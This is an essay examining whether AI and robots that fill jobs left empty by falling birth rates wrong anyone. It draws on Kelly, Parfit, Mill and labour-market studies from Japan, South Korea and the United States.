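# Filling Vacated Roles versus Displacing People: Does the Distinction Make AI Succession Peaceful?

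## What is the difference between filling an empty role and displacing someone?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots can now do much of the work that people do for a living, and in a growing number of countries there are fewer people each year to do it. Some writers and business leaders conclude that machines will take over work that no one is left to do, and so will displace nobody. AI succession is the passing of humanity's place, as worker, decision-maker or dominant kind of mind, to artificial systems. It might be peaceful if machines only ever filled roles that people had already left.

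Displacement happens when a machine takes a role from a person who holds it and wants to keep it, as when a bank dismisses its tellers and installs machines. A vacancy is a role that nobody holds, such as the doctor's post at a village clinic whose only doctor retired two years ago. Calling the post vacant leaves open whether anyone has a claim to it, such as a student who hopes to practise there or a doctor waiting abroad for a visa. The vacancy argument is that AI wrongs no one by taking roles that population decline has left empty.

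### Kelly's handoff

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, states the claim most clearly in *The Handoff to Bots* (2025), an essay on his blog The Technium. He writes that "we are replacing never-to-be-born humans with bots", rather than existing humans or unborn ones. An existing worker can lose a job, and someone born in 2030 can grow up to find no job open, but a never-to-be-born person will never exist. Kelly does not spell out a moral argument, but the passage reads as reassurance, and it reassures only if people who never exist can have no complaint.

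Kelly starts with falling fertility. He says every developed country except Israel has fallen below replacement fertility, the level at which a population without migration stays constant (about 2.1 births per woman). No country that dropped below that level has risen back above it. Governments have tried housing, childcare and payments of up to $75,000 per newborn, but none of these has reversed the decline.

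For about 900 years, according to Kelly, population and living standards rose together, each feeding the other. With a shrinking population, businesses have fewer workers and customers every year, and capitalism as we know it has relied on growth in both. Kelly expects AI agents and robots to fill both roles, doing the producing and most of the consuming. Most goods will go to other machines, and most messages will pass between machines. He gives the example of agents that watch a million times more video than he does, so that what he watches is far better. He therefore calls humans the main beneficiaries of this economy, even though they will make and buy little in it. He expects them to be free for art, exploration, invention, and sitting with each other when they are sick.

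Part of Kelly's argument goes well beyond filling vacancies. He wants no human in any job where productivity matters, which covers most jobs today. Giving a working accountant's job to a machine displaces the accountant, whatever the birth rate. Kelly might answer that he means tasks people find a waste of their talent, and that nobody is displaced from a job they are glad to leave. But whether they are glad to leave depends a good deal on what they would live on afterwards, and he says only that the new economy may involve a universal basic income.

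The essay also goes beyond labour policy and describes a possible succession. Kelly rejects the common belief that population will shrink to a comfortable size and level off. He writes that it will keep falling to zero unless something reverses the decline, and he does not know what would. He describes a vast machine economy that serves "the relatively few humans that remain", and asks his readers to "repopulate" the planet with synthetic agents in time. He does not discuss what purpose the machine economy would serve once no humans remained.

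### How far the population figures support Kelly

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The United Nations estimated an 80 per cent probability that world population will peak within this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the UN's central projection has the population reaching about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100.

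Some economists expect the world's population to peak much sooner than the UN does. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility is probably already below replacement, and that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1" (abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They put the global replacement level nearer 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries. Aris reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) that their figures put the peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN's projected peak is three decades later and 1.3 billion higher.

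Kelly gets some of this wrong. He says the official date for the start of population decline is about four decades away, but it is about six. His own guess of two decades, perhaps as early as 2040, is earlier even than Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's. He also says official projections expect world fertility to recover above replacement, whereas the UN's central projection, according to Aris, has it falling below replacement in about two decades. He places the last sustained fall in human numbers a thousand years ago, but *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the plague of the 14th century. His complaint that forecasters keep overestimating births has better support. Aris notes that, in recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

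Japan fits his account closely. Its fertility rate fell to a record low of 1.14 in 2025, with 671,236 births, the tenth yearly fall in a row (Japan Herald, *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*). South Korea's rate is lower but rising. It was 0.8 in 2025, up 0.05 from the year before (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). It reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, and births over the first nine months rose 14.3 per cent, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). Deaths still exceeded births by 4,705 in September (Xinhua, *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September*, 2026).

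The rate is still far below 2.1, so Kelly's statement that such a recovery has never happened stands as he worded it. Yearly figures also need careful reading. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2026) separate the period birth rate, a snapshot of one year, from the cohort birth rate, the number of children that women of one generation have over their lives. If couples who had put off having children all have them within a few years, the period rate jumps but the cohort rate may hardly move. Geruso and Spears found that cohort rates have not rebounded where they have fallen low. They still call future birth rates uncertain, and it is too early to know how many children today's Korean women will have had by the end of their childbearing years.

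Kelly's "zero" comes from compounding. If women have *f* children each, every generation is roughly *f*/2.1 times the size of the one before it. At South Korea's 0.9 the ratio is about 0.43, so 100 people have some 43 children and 18 grandchildren. At 1.5 the ratio is 0.71, and after ten generations, or about three centuries, a generation is down to 3.5 per cent of its original size. The decline continues as long as *f* stays below 2.1. Geruso and Spears (2023) likewise argue that a few centuries of the fertility rates now normal for most of humanity would be enough to shrink the species drastically, even without a plague. Three centuries is a long time for a trend to hold, though, as Kelly acknowledges with the word "unless".

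Geography matters as much to the vacancy argument as total population, because world population is still growing and depopulation can have emptied roles only in particular places. The International Monetary Fund's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projects that over the coming quarter century Japan will lose 18 million people and South Korea 6.5 million, while Africa's share of the world's population will grow from 19 to 26 per cent. Many people elsewhere may be willing to take a post that is vacant in Japan.

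### The same thought in business

Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, told a World Economic Forum meeting in Riyadh in April 2024 that among developed countries "the big winners are countries that have shrinking populations". His remarks appear in The Sociable's *Social problems in substituting humans for machines will be easier*. Fink reasoned that countries with few births and closed borders will develop robots and AI quickly, and that higher productivity will then raise living standards even as their populations shrink. He said the social problems of "substituting humans for machines", by which he plainly meant replacing humans with machines, will be "far easier" in those countries.

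This forecast about social friction is plausible, since few people will protest where few lose their jobs. But friction depends on how many people object and how much power they have, and neither shows whether anyone has been treated unjustly. A company that breaks its pension promise to thirty elderly workers in a remote town may meet no resistance. A union may strike for months over losing a privilege it should never have had, such as jobs reserved for members' sons. "Easier" is also only a comparison, and Fink did not say that nobody would lose. Rogelberg reported in *BlackRock's billionaire CEO warns AI could be capitalism's next big failure* (2026) that Fink gave a much darker account of AI in January 2026, against the background of three decades of inequality since the Cold War.

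Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, came closer to the vacancy argument that same month at CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas. He called robots "AI immigrants" and put the worldwide shortage of workers in the "tens of millions", according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia CEO praises robots as 'AI immigrants'* (2026). He said robots would create jobs because a growing economy hires more people. Nvidia invests heavily in the software that makes robots work, so Huang has a commercial interest in this argument. Elon Musk makes a similar one, often citing population decline as a reason to automate.

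Huang ran together two reasons why a post might be empty. One is that there are too few people. The other is that people have turned the work down. Tom's Hardware quoted him in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'* (2026) as saying that robots would do work "that maybe we decided not to do anymore". But people turn down work at a given wage and under given conditions, and some of them would accept it on better terms. Such a person is a would-be holder, meaning a living person who would take a role if someone offered it on acceptable terms. Fink's winning countries also have would-be holders, since he says these countries "don't allow anybody to come in". No one in these cases loses a job to a machine, but some of the people it stands in for are alive and would like the work, so they are not among Kelly's never-to-be-born.

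### Harming and wronging

Harming someone means making them worse off, while wronging someone means violating a claim they have, such as a right, a promise or a fair expectation. The two often go together, but either can happen without the other. If a better baker opens across the street, the old baker may go bankrupt and still have no grounds for complaint. If a friend reads your diary and you never find out, the friend has still wronged you, even though you may be no worse off.

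Displacing someone does not by itself mean wronging them. A typist who loses a job to a machine is harmed, but if the employer gave proper notice and kept every promise, it takes further argument to show that the employer wronged the typist. Defenders of automation have long relied on this point, but they face a similar problem with empty roles. Even if nobody held a role, someone may have had a claim to it, or a claim about what should happen to it. So the argument that filling an empty role wrongs no one needs a further premise about such claims, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

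### A post, an occupation, a species

How strong the premise looks depends on the scale at which it is applied. At the scale of a single job, a care home in rural Japan might advertise for a night assistant, get no applicants for a year, and buy a monitoring system. We can check who held the job before, whether anyone applied, and what the home offered. If the wage was decent and no one applied, it is hard to name anyone with a grievance.

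The distinction is harder to apply to a whole occupation. Suppose a country's translators all retire voluntarily over thirty years, and an AI system fills each vacancy. No translator loses a job, but the country ends up with no human translators, no courses to train them, and few people who can tell whether a machine translation is good. Roles in public institutions are a further complication because they affect many people who would never want to hold them. If software took over the cases of each retiring judge, it would displace no judge, but people who come before the court could still object that they have a claim to a human judge. Pointing out that the seat was vacant would not answer that objection.

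The word "role" fits less well when applied to the whole species, because no employer created humanity's place in the world and there is no pool of applicants outside humanity. In the gentlest version of Kelly's future, everyone lives out a full life, people have too few children to replace themselves, and machines keep things running as the population falls. Philosophers can treat this as voluntary extinction, in which humanity ends because people have too few children, without killing or coercion. Nobody is displaced at any point. But a care home that regrets installing its monitoring system can advertise for an assistant again only while there are people to apply, and after the last generation there would be none.

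## Why would filling an empty role wrong no one?

Written out, the vacancy argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An act is wrong only if there is or will be someone whom it wrongs.
2. An empty role has no holder, so filling it wrongs no holder.
3. People who are never born have no claims, so filling a role they might have held does not wrong them.
4. Therefore, filling an empty role with a machine is not wrong.

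Premises 2 and 3 don't cover living people who do not hold the role but may have a claim to it, such as an unemployed driver who wants a vacant job at a bus depot. If we assume for now that no such person has a claim, the argument depends only on the three stated premises.

### The No Complainants Claim

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher whose work shaped the modern study of duties to future people, called premise 1 the No Complainants Claim in his unfinished paper *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). He granted that the claim has "moral force", although much of the paper counts against it.

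The claim that filling an empty role wrongs no one is appealing if right and wrong hold between people. James Lewis (2019), in *The moral nexus, by R. Jay Wallace*, gives the example of bullying. Your obligation not to bully me goes together with my claim that you don't, which I can express by protesting. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism has a similar structure. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Suppose we add that people can reasonably reject a principle only if it would be worse for them in some way. Then people who are never born can't reasonably reject any principle, and as Parfit puts it, "we can't owe anything to people who never exist".

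Scanlon did not think that what we owe to other people covers all of morality. Someone who burns the last copy of a forgotten symphony may wrong nobody, but many of us would still call the act wrong. Anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt premise 1 that doesn't depend on population.

The No Complainants Claim is easy to confuse with the stricter principle that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells a case from James Woodward that shows the difference. An airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged Smith. So a defender of the vacancy argument must show more than that nobody ends up worse off when a machine takes an empty post.

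Showing that nobody has a right to the post may not be enough to show that filling it wrongs no one. Nicolas Cornell argues in a 2025 book, which Crescente Molina reviews in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, that one person can wrong another without violating any right. If Cornell is correct, we cannot always identify whom an act has wronged by checking whose rights it violated. This matters for living people affected by a vacancy, but not for the never-born, since a wrong of this kind still needs someone to suffer it.

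### The never-born and the non-identity problem

A fact about reproduction supports premise 3. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argued that who we are depends on when our parents conceived us. If they had waited a few months, a different egg and sperm would have met, and they would have had a different child. If Japanese couples had had more children in 1995, some of those children might be driving buses today, but nobody can say who they would have been, because small changes in timing would have produced different people. The missing drivers are therefore not particular people whom someone has kept out of a job.

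Kelly's child born in 2030, by contrast, will be a particular person, and premise 1 applies to that child because it covers anyone who is or *will be* wronged.

But the same fact about reproduction raises a problem for premise 1. Parfit imagined a woman called Clare who is deciding when to have a child. If she conceives now, the child will have a disease that causes no symptoms until it kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child who lives to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait, but if she goes ahead, it is hard to say whom she wrongs. The child who dies at forty has a life well worth living and would never have existed if Clare had waited, and the child who would have lived to eighty never exists.

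This is the non-identity problem, in which an act can seem clearly wrong even though it is worse for no one. It also arises for whole societies. If a country chooses a cheap energy policy that worsens global warming, the choice gradually changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, none of the people killed by the resulting floods and heat waves would have existed under a cleaner policy.

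A defender of premise 1 might reply that Clare wrongs her child without making the child worse off, as the airline agent wronged Smith. Parfit answered by comparing Clare with Sarah. Any child Sarah had would have the disease, however long she waited, but most people think she may have a child anyway. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. If Clare acts wrongly and Sarah does not, it must be because Clare could easily have had a different child with a longer life.

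The philosopher David Boonin accepts that mothers like Clare do nothing wrong. He admits that this is implausible, and that it is even harder to say the same of a policy that makes us slightly richer but whose toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later. But he thinks every other solution is at least as hard to believe. Parfit disagreed, and argued for the principle that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could have done something else that would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw.

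I find Parfit's principle more believable than Boonin's conclusion, but how much it damages the vacancy argument depends on the size of the role.

A defender who gives up premise 1 has to show that automating a vacant post does not make things go much worse than some blameless alternative. This is easy to show for a bus route without a driver, since the likely alternative is no bus. It is much harder to show for humanity's place as a whole. Parfit thought the end of human history would probably be very much worse, even if it were worse for no one.

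Giving up premise 1 does not necessarily favour people over machines, either. Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so while sacrificing little ourselves, even if this changes who those generations are. He concludes that artificial creatures with much better lives than ours should eventually replace us.

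### The asymmetry in procreation

Many people hold two beliefs about having children that fit the vacancy argument well. They think we have no moral duty to create happy people just because they would be happy, but we do have a duty not to create miserable ones. Pummer calls this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* explains that a "happy" person here is someone whose life is worth living. The philosopher Jan Narveson first put the two beliefs together in 1967. He later wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

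The No Complainants Claim would explain both beliefs. A miserable child has a complaint, but a happy child who is never conceived doesn't exist to have one. A couple who stop at one child therefore don't wrong the sibling they could have had, and a country full of such couples doesn't wrong the people who would have become its bus drivers.

Parfit had once suggested a similar explanation, that an act cannot be wrong if it is bad for nobody who ever lives. In *A Reply to Sterba*, Parfit (1987) stressed that he had later rejected it, because anyone who accepts it cannot solve the non-identity problem. His 2017 paper adds another objection. If starting a life full of suffering can be bad for the person who lives it, then starting a happy life can be good for that person. Our reasons to prevent misery may be stronger than our reasons to create happiness, but Parfit thought they could differ only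 in degree.

Other philosophers defend the asymmetry without relying on premise 1. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to make people's lives go well are conditional on those people existing. Promises seem to work similarly. If you promised to help a friend move house, you have a reason to turn up, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise this account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

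This dispute weakens premise 1 more than premise 3. Even if Parfit is right that a happy life benefits the person who lives it, nobody goes without that benefit when the person never exists. He objects to premise 1 on the grounds that an outcome can be worse, and an act wrong, without anyone having a grievance. Even if that objection succeeds, people who are never born have no claim on an empty job.

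### Ten bus drivers

Premise 2 is easiest to test on a small example. Suppose a bus company has ten drivers. In the dismissal case, it dismisses four of them and automates their routes. In the retirement case, four drivers retire when they want to, the company advertises their jobs at good pay, and it automates the routes only after nobody applies. Both cases end with six drivers and four automated routes, but the four dismissed drivers may have several claims that nobody has in the retirement case.

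The most obvious thing displaced workers lose is their livelihood. *Do Workers Want Security* points out that losing a job deprives people of their main source of income and endangers their daily living. A driver with a mortgage can reasonably ask the company not to cut off her wages without a good reason and enough notice. In the retirement case, nobody's wages stop before they choose to stop working.

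Some of the drivers may also have relied on the company. One might have turned down a railway job because her manager told her that her route was safe. Collins argues in *Relational and associational justice in work* that employment contracts are incomplete by design, so they depend on both sides acting in good faith. A manager who gives that assurance while ordering the driverless buses is not acting in good faith. In the retirement case, nobody turned down other work for the sake of the vacant jobs.

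Even without a promise, someone who has driven the same route for twenty years will have settled expectations about the next ten. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living*, Scripter (2026) argues, in reply to John Danaher, that the meaning people find in their work depends on their own histories, so other activities cannot fully make up for losing it. Danaher thinks people can find excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary work, and would do so more often if paid work took less time. Both may be right, since a former driver might come to love coaching a youth football team and still miss the passengers she had known since they were at school.

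However, Scripter leaves questions of justice aside, and missing something does not by itself give anyone a claim to it. Expectations have more moral weight when people formed them under fair rules that encouraged them to plan ahead. For example, drivers' expectation of keeping their jobs has more weight if the company told them when they started to expect a career and tied their pensions to long service.

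The drivers also have a claim to fair treatment. Bhargava and Young (2021), in *The Ethics of Employment-at-Will*, quote an argument by Patricia Werhane and colleagues that a firm need not give a robot reasons for getting rid of it, but should give them to a person, who can understand them. The bus company has a reason, since the machines are cheaper, so this claim does not entitle the drivers to stay. But they can still ask why it chose these four out of ten. If it picked them because they had complained about unsafe shifts, it wronged them, even if it was entitled to cut four jobs.

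### Mill on losing out

Suppose instead that the company gives long notice, keeps its promises and chooses the four by lot. They are still worse off, like the typist who lost a job to a machine, but has anyone wronged them?

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave a well-known reason to think that filling an empty role wrongs no one. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from the disappointment of others, but Mill wrote that "society admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this. He thought society should interfere only when people win by fraud, treachery or force, because people in general are better off if the fear of disappointing rivals does not hold anyone back.

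Mill's argument covers much displacement, but it doesn't fully fit the bus drivers' case. His examples involve people who hoped to win something, while the drivers already have their jobs and have built their lives around them. The manager's false assurance about the safe route might well count as treachery. Mill also said that such conflicts of interest often arise from bad social institutions, which leaves open whether the rules that let the company dismiss its drivers are good. Because he appealed to the general interest, his argument is weaker where automation enriches a few owners and does little for anyone else.

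### Job security and the right to work

Philosophers and lawyers who defend job security think that employees have stronger claims than Mill's competitors do. *In Defence of (Efficiently Administered) ‘Just Cause’ Dismissal Laws* gives two reasons for requiring employers to have a good reason for dismissing someone. The requirement prevents needless harm to workers whose social and psychological well-being depends on the job, and it gives workers some security in return for submitting to an employer's authority. A driver who has taken a company's orders for twenty years has given it something that a losing examination candidate never gave the winner. But the article also argues that dismissal should be quick and cheap where there is just cause, and a company that no longer needs a driver may have just cause.

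In most American jobs, by contrast, the law presumes employment at will, so either side can end the job at any time and for any reason. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defends this rule as efficient and good for both sides' freedom. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replies that a worker usually loses much more by quitting than a firm loses when one worker leaves, so the rule gives employers arbitrary power over their staff. Bhargava and Young think much of this debate confuses what the law should allow with how employers should behave. Even if the law is right to let the bus company dismiss its drivers without explanation, the company may still wrong them by doing so. Mill's argument is also partly about the law, but he denied disappointed competitors a moral right as well as a legal one.

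The political theorist Tom Parr takes a position between Mill's and the view that people have a right to keep their jobs. In *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation* (2022), Parr argues that we can embrace automation so long as we compensate the workers whose livelihoods it destroys by creating new job opportunities. In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (2022), he bases the response to technological unemployment on people's own attitudes to that risk, so he does not have to say why work is valuable. In more recent work, which he summarises in *Justice in the Labor Market* (Blog of the APA, 2025), he argues that labour policy should aim, within limits, at equal bargaining power. On that view, it matters whether the drivers could ever negotiate over retraining or severance pay. If they had to accept whatever the company offered, its keeping to the contract proves less than Mill's argument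 would suggest.

A right to work would go further, but it would be a right to some job rather than a particular one. *The moral imperative and social rationality of government-guaranteed employment and reskilling* begins with the harms of unemployment, including depression, divorce and suicide. It argues that rich societies choose to tolerate permanent unemployment mainly to keep prices stable. If everyone else benefits from stable prices, the unemployed can fairly ask the government for work or training in return. That gives the four drivers a claim against the government, but the bus company could still automate their routes. *Reflections on Justice and the Robot Tax* is more sceptical about protecting jobs. Taxing machines to save jobs could cost consumers some of the income they would gain from automation, and the article questions the moral ideal behind the policy.

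None of these arguments gives the drivers an unconditional right to keep their routes, and Mill's view holds up well on that point. But the drivers do have a claim to honesty, notice, fair selection and some help finding other work, and a company or government that denies them these may wrong them. A living person who is displaced may therefore have a complaint, and whether it is a good one depends on how the displacement happens.

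In the retirement case nobody can make that complaint, because nobody lost a job. But an unanswered advertisement shows only that no one wanted to drive those four routes on the terms offered that year. The company may still owe something to the passengers who would rather have a human driver late at night, or to a sixteen-year-old in the town who was hoping to drive a bus one day.

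## Is AI filling roles that people have left, or keeping people out?

A sixteen-year-old who hopes to drive a bus can lose that chance without anyone losing a job. A company can shrink its workforce by attrition, which means not replacing people who retire or resign, so the cuts don't appear in dismissal figures. This may shut nobody out if there are too few young people to take the posts, but if there are plenty, using machines instead keeps some of them out even though no current worker is displaced. Recent labour-market studies have found signs of both, mostly in different kinds of work.

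### When young workers are scarce

The best evidence that machines fill gaps left by missing people is historical. Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970, when children born in 1950 had reached working age, to 2020. Countries that had one fewer birth a year per 100 inhabitants ended up with about 27 per cent higher output per working-age adult. A difference of one birth per 100 inhabitants is large, about half the fall in the world's birth rate since 1950. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 5 to 49 per cent. But total output was no lower in countries with low birth rates, so fewer workers produced about as much.

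Wages followed a similar pattern across American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. In zones where the 1950 birth rate was one point lower, wages grew about 8 per cent more between 1970 and 2020. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a larger figure of roughly 16 per cent (15 log points) for 1940 birth rates and wage growth from 1960 to 2020. Machines that push people out of work tend to hold wages down, so rising wages lend some support to the vacancy argument.

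Acemoglu and colleagues think firms automate when young workers are hard to find. Countries with lower birth rates had more patents for labour-saving technology, more high-tech exports and faster productivity growth. The researchers found little support for other possible causes, such as more women in paid work, better schooling and the move out of farming. They also found that two of the earlier findings that ageing slows growth depended heavily on the choice of places and control variables.

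Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older, so the researchers used deaths in the Second World War to separate the two effects. Civilian deaths mainly made a country's population smaller, while military deaths also made it older, because most soldiers were young. Countries with more war deaths overall had lower output per worker afterwards, but military deaths were associated with higher output per worker. A shortage of young workers, rather than a smaller population, therefore seems to lead firms to automate.

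This is close to what Kelly describes, but the data end in 2020, before generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) came into wide use. Industrial machinery is expensive to install and pays off best where workers are scarce. An AI subscription costs about the same in a city full of unemployed graduates as in a village that is losing people, so labor shortages may now have less influence on where firms automate.

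Workers can be scarce for reasons other than low birth rates. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Michael Clemens and others, who found that farms adopted more machinery when immigration restrictions cut their supply of workers. Many of the workers kept out had done the job before. We can't tell from figures on patents and output whether a machine is doing the work of people who were never born or of people who could not get a visa.

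### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japanese nursing homes are a closer test, because they have struggled for years to find staff. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and found, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, that those that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they estimate that doubling a home's monitoring robots, which alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls, was associated with about 3 per cent more caregivers, or 1.2 extra people. Homes with more robots also used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores, but residents fell more often in homes with more of the robots that help them move around.

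These are correlations, and they could mislead in either direction. A well-run home may be good at both buying robots and keeping staff, while another may buy robots because it can't recruit. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in 2017 data on 857 homes by using an instrument, which is something that affects whether a home has robots but should not otherwise affect its staffing.

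The researchers compared care homes across Japanese prefectures with different subsidies to estimate how robots affected staffing, rather than how staffing problems affected robot purchases. From 2015, some prefectures began to help homes buy care robots, typically paying half the cost, up to about $1,000 per robot. Some planned to subsidise more than one robot per home and others none. A home in a generous prefecture was therefore more likely to have robots for reasons that had little to do with its own management or staffing.

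On this estimate, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28 per cent and the number of nurses by 39 per cent, and made managers less likely to describe retention as a problem. A simple comparison found only 3 to 8 per cent more staff in homes with robots than in homes without them. The researchers suggest that this comparison understated the effect because homes in places with few available carers may be more likely to buy robots. The larger figures are reliable only if prefectures with generous subsidies did not differ in other ways that affect hiring. The researchers found no noticeable differences in local labour markets, and 43 of the 47 prefectures offered subsidies by 2019, so the prefectures may have differed mainly in how early they started offering them.

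All the additional staff were non-regular workers, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, and robots roughly doubled that number. The number of regular staff may have fallen slightly, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell. The survey also did not record hours worked, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time carers would appear to have added staff. The study is good evidence that robots did not empty these homes of workers, but weaker evidence that they created more work for people.

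The robots also did much less than Kelly has in mind. Most monitored beds or helped with lifting, and people did the rest. Lee and colleagues found that carers put more effort into "human touch" tasks as robots took on others. The robots in these homes seem to have helped mainly by making a hard job easier to stay in, rather than by filling vacant jobs.

### Young people in South Korea

If AI is filling empty roles anywhere, South Korea is a likely place, because its birth rate is among the lowest in the world. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026), an August 2026 study by the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, found that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier. Of these lost jobs, 268,000 (94 per cent) were in industries with high AI exposure, meaning that current AI can perform or assist with a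 large share of their tasks. Young people's share of new hires also fell, from an average of 36.9 per cent in 2014–2019 to 29.3 per cent in 2024–2026.

Young people's share of new hires fell partly because there are fewer young people. The bank said population decline may have contributed significantly, according to IANS's *AI exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026). People aged 19 to 34 made up 28.3 per cent of South Korea's population in 2000 and 20.2 per cent in 2024. If that decline was steady, population change alone would have lowered the young share of new hires from 36.9 to about 33 per cent, roughly half the actual drop. This is only a rough estimate because the age groups don't match exactly.

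A smaller population would not by itself lower the youth employment rate, the proportion of young people who have a job. But that rate has been falling too. The Asia Business Daily's *Youth Job Market Tightens Further* (2026) put it at 43.6 per cent in January 2026, down 1.2 percentage points in a year. By then, the number of young people in work had fallen for 39 months in a row, and the employment rate had fallen for 21. This is consistent with population decline causing much of the fall in the number in work at first, and something else adding to it later. In July, the number in work fell for the 45th month in a row, and the employment rate was still falling (Financial News' *Employment Rose by More Than 100,000* (2026)).

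Meanwhile, people in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the four years, 173,000 of them in highly exposed industries. South Korea has many people of that age because birth rates were much higher when they were born, which also explains part of this growth. Even so, employers in these industries still had work for people to do.

Unemployment figures are harder to interpret. IANS gives an average rate of 8.2 per cent for young university graduates in 2019–2022, and 8 per cent for those with less education. After 2022 both rates fell, to 7 and 5.4 per cent, but the gap between them widened. However, people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The Bank of Korea also tracks people who are "resting", meaning they are not working, studying, training or looking for a job, and have no specific reason such as illness or childcare. The Korea Times' *More young Koreans opt out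 of labor market amid AI shift* (2026) reported that the "resting" share for ages 20 to 34 rose from 14.6 per cent in 2019 to 22.3 per cent in 2025. Some of these people may not want a job, while others may be would-be holders who have given up on finding a decent one.

The bank warned against blaming AI alone. Oh Sam-il, who leads its employment research team, said that some see the decline as a return to normal after firms overhired following the pandemic. Oh also pointed to remote work and to employers' long-standing preference for experienced staff. In 2025 the bank had attributed 40 per cent of the gap in employment rates between people in their twenties and thirties to the growth of experienced hiring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s*. Oh thinks AI has accelerated changes already under way. Young people use AI the most and adapt to it most easily,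 so Oh thinks they could eventually benefit from it the most.

Part of the decline came from job losses rather than reduced hiring. In highly exposed industries, the number of young people who lost their jobs rose from 37,000 in 2016–2019 to 49,000 in the most recent four years. Some of them may have been displaced in the ordinary sense, though the figures don't show whether AI took over their work.

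In October 2026 the bank looked at the quality of the jobs young people do find. Jun (2026) reported in *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* that more of them have gone into temporary or daily work since 2023. Hong (2026) adds in *AI에 밀리고 경력직에 치이고⋯저임금 일자리 내몰린 청년들* that the number of young people entering the better part of the labour market, with regular and more secure jobs, is down by about 15 to 20 per cent. Of the young people who said they hoped to work for a large company, 88 per cent had not entered that part of the market within a year.

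The bank also blamed an economy led by chipmaking, which creates few regular jobs, and rules that make it expensive for firms to replace staff. Those rules complicate the case for job security, because protecting a bus company's current drivers may make the company less willing to hire the sixteen-year-old.

### The United States and France

American payroll data show more clearly how young people come to be missing from a workforce. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. It follows the same set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

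Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment at the firms they studied rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations.

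The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left. Reducing hiring is attrition, which displaces nobody. But a shortage of young people can't easily explain the reduction, because employers in other occupations were hiring more people of the same age. Young people might have chosen to avoid exposed occupations, but then employers would probably have had to raise pay to attract them. The researchers found that employment had adjusted rather than base pay.

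Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people use it to support their own work. The Bank of Korea found a similar difference between industries.

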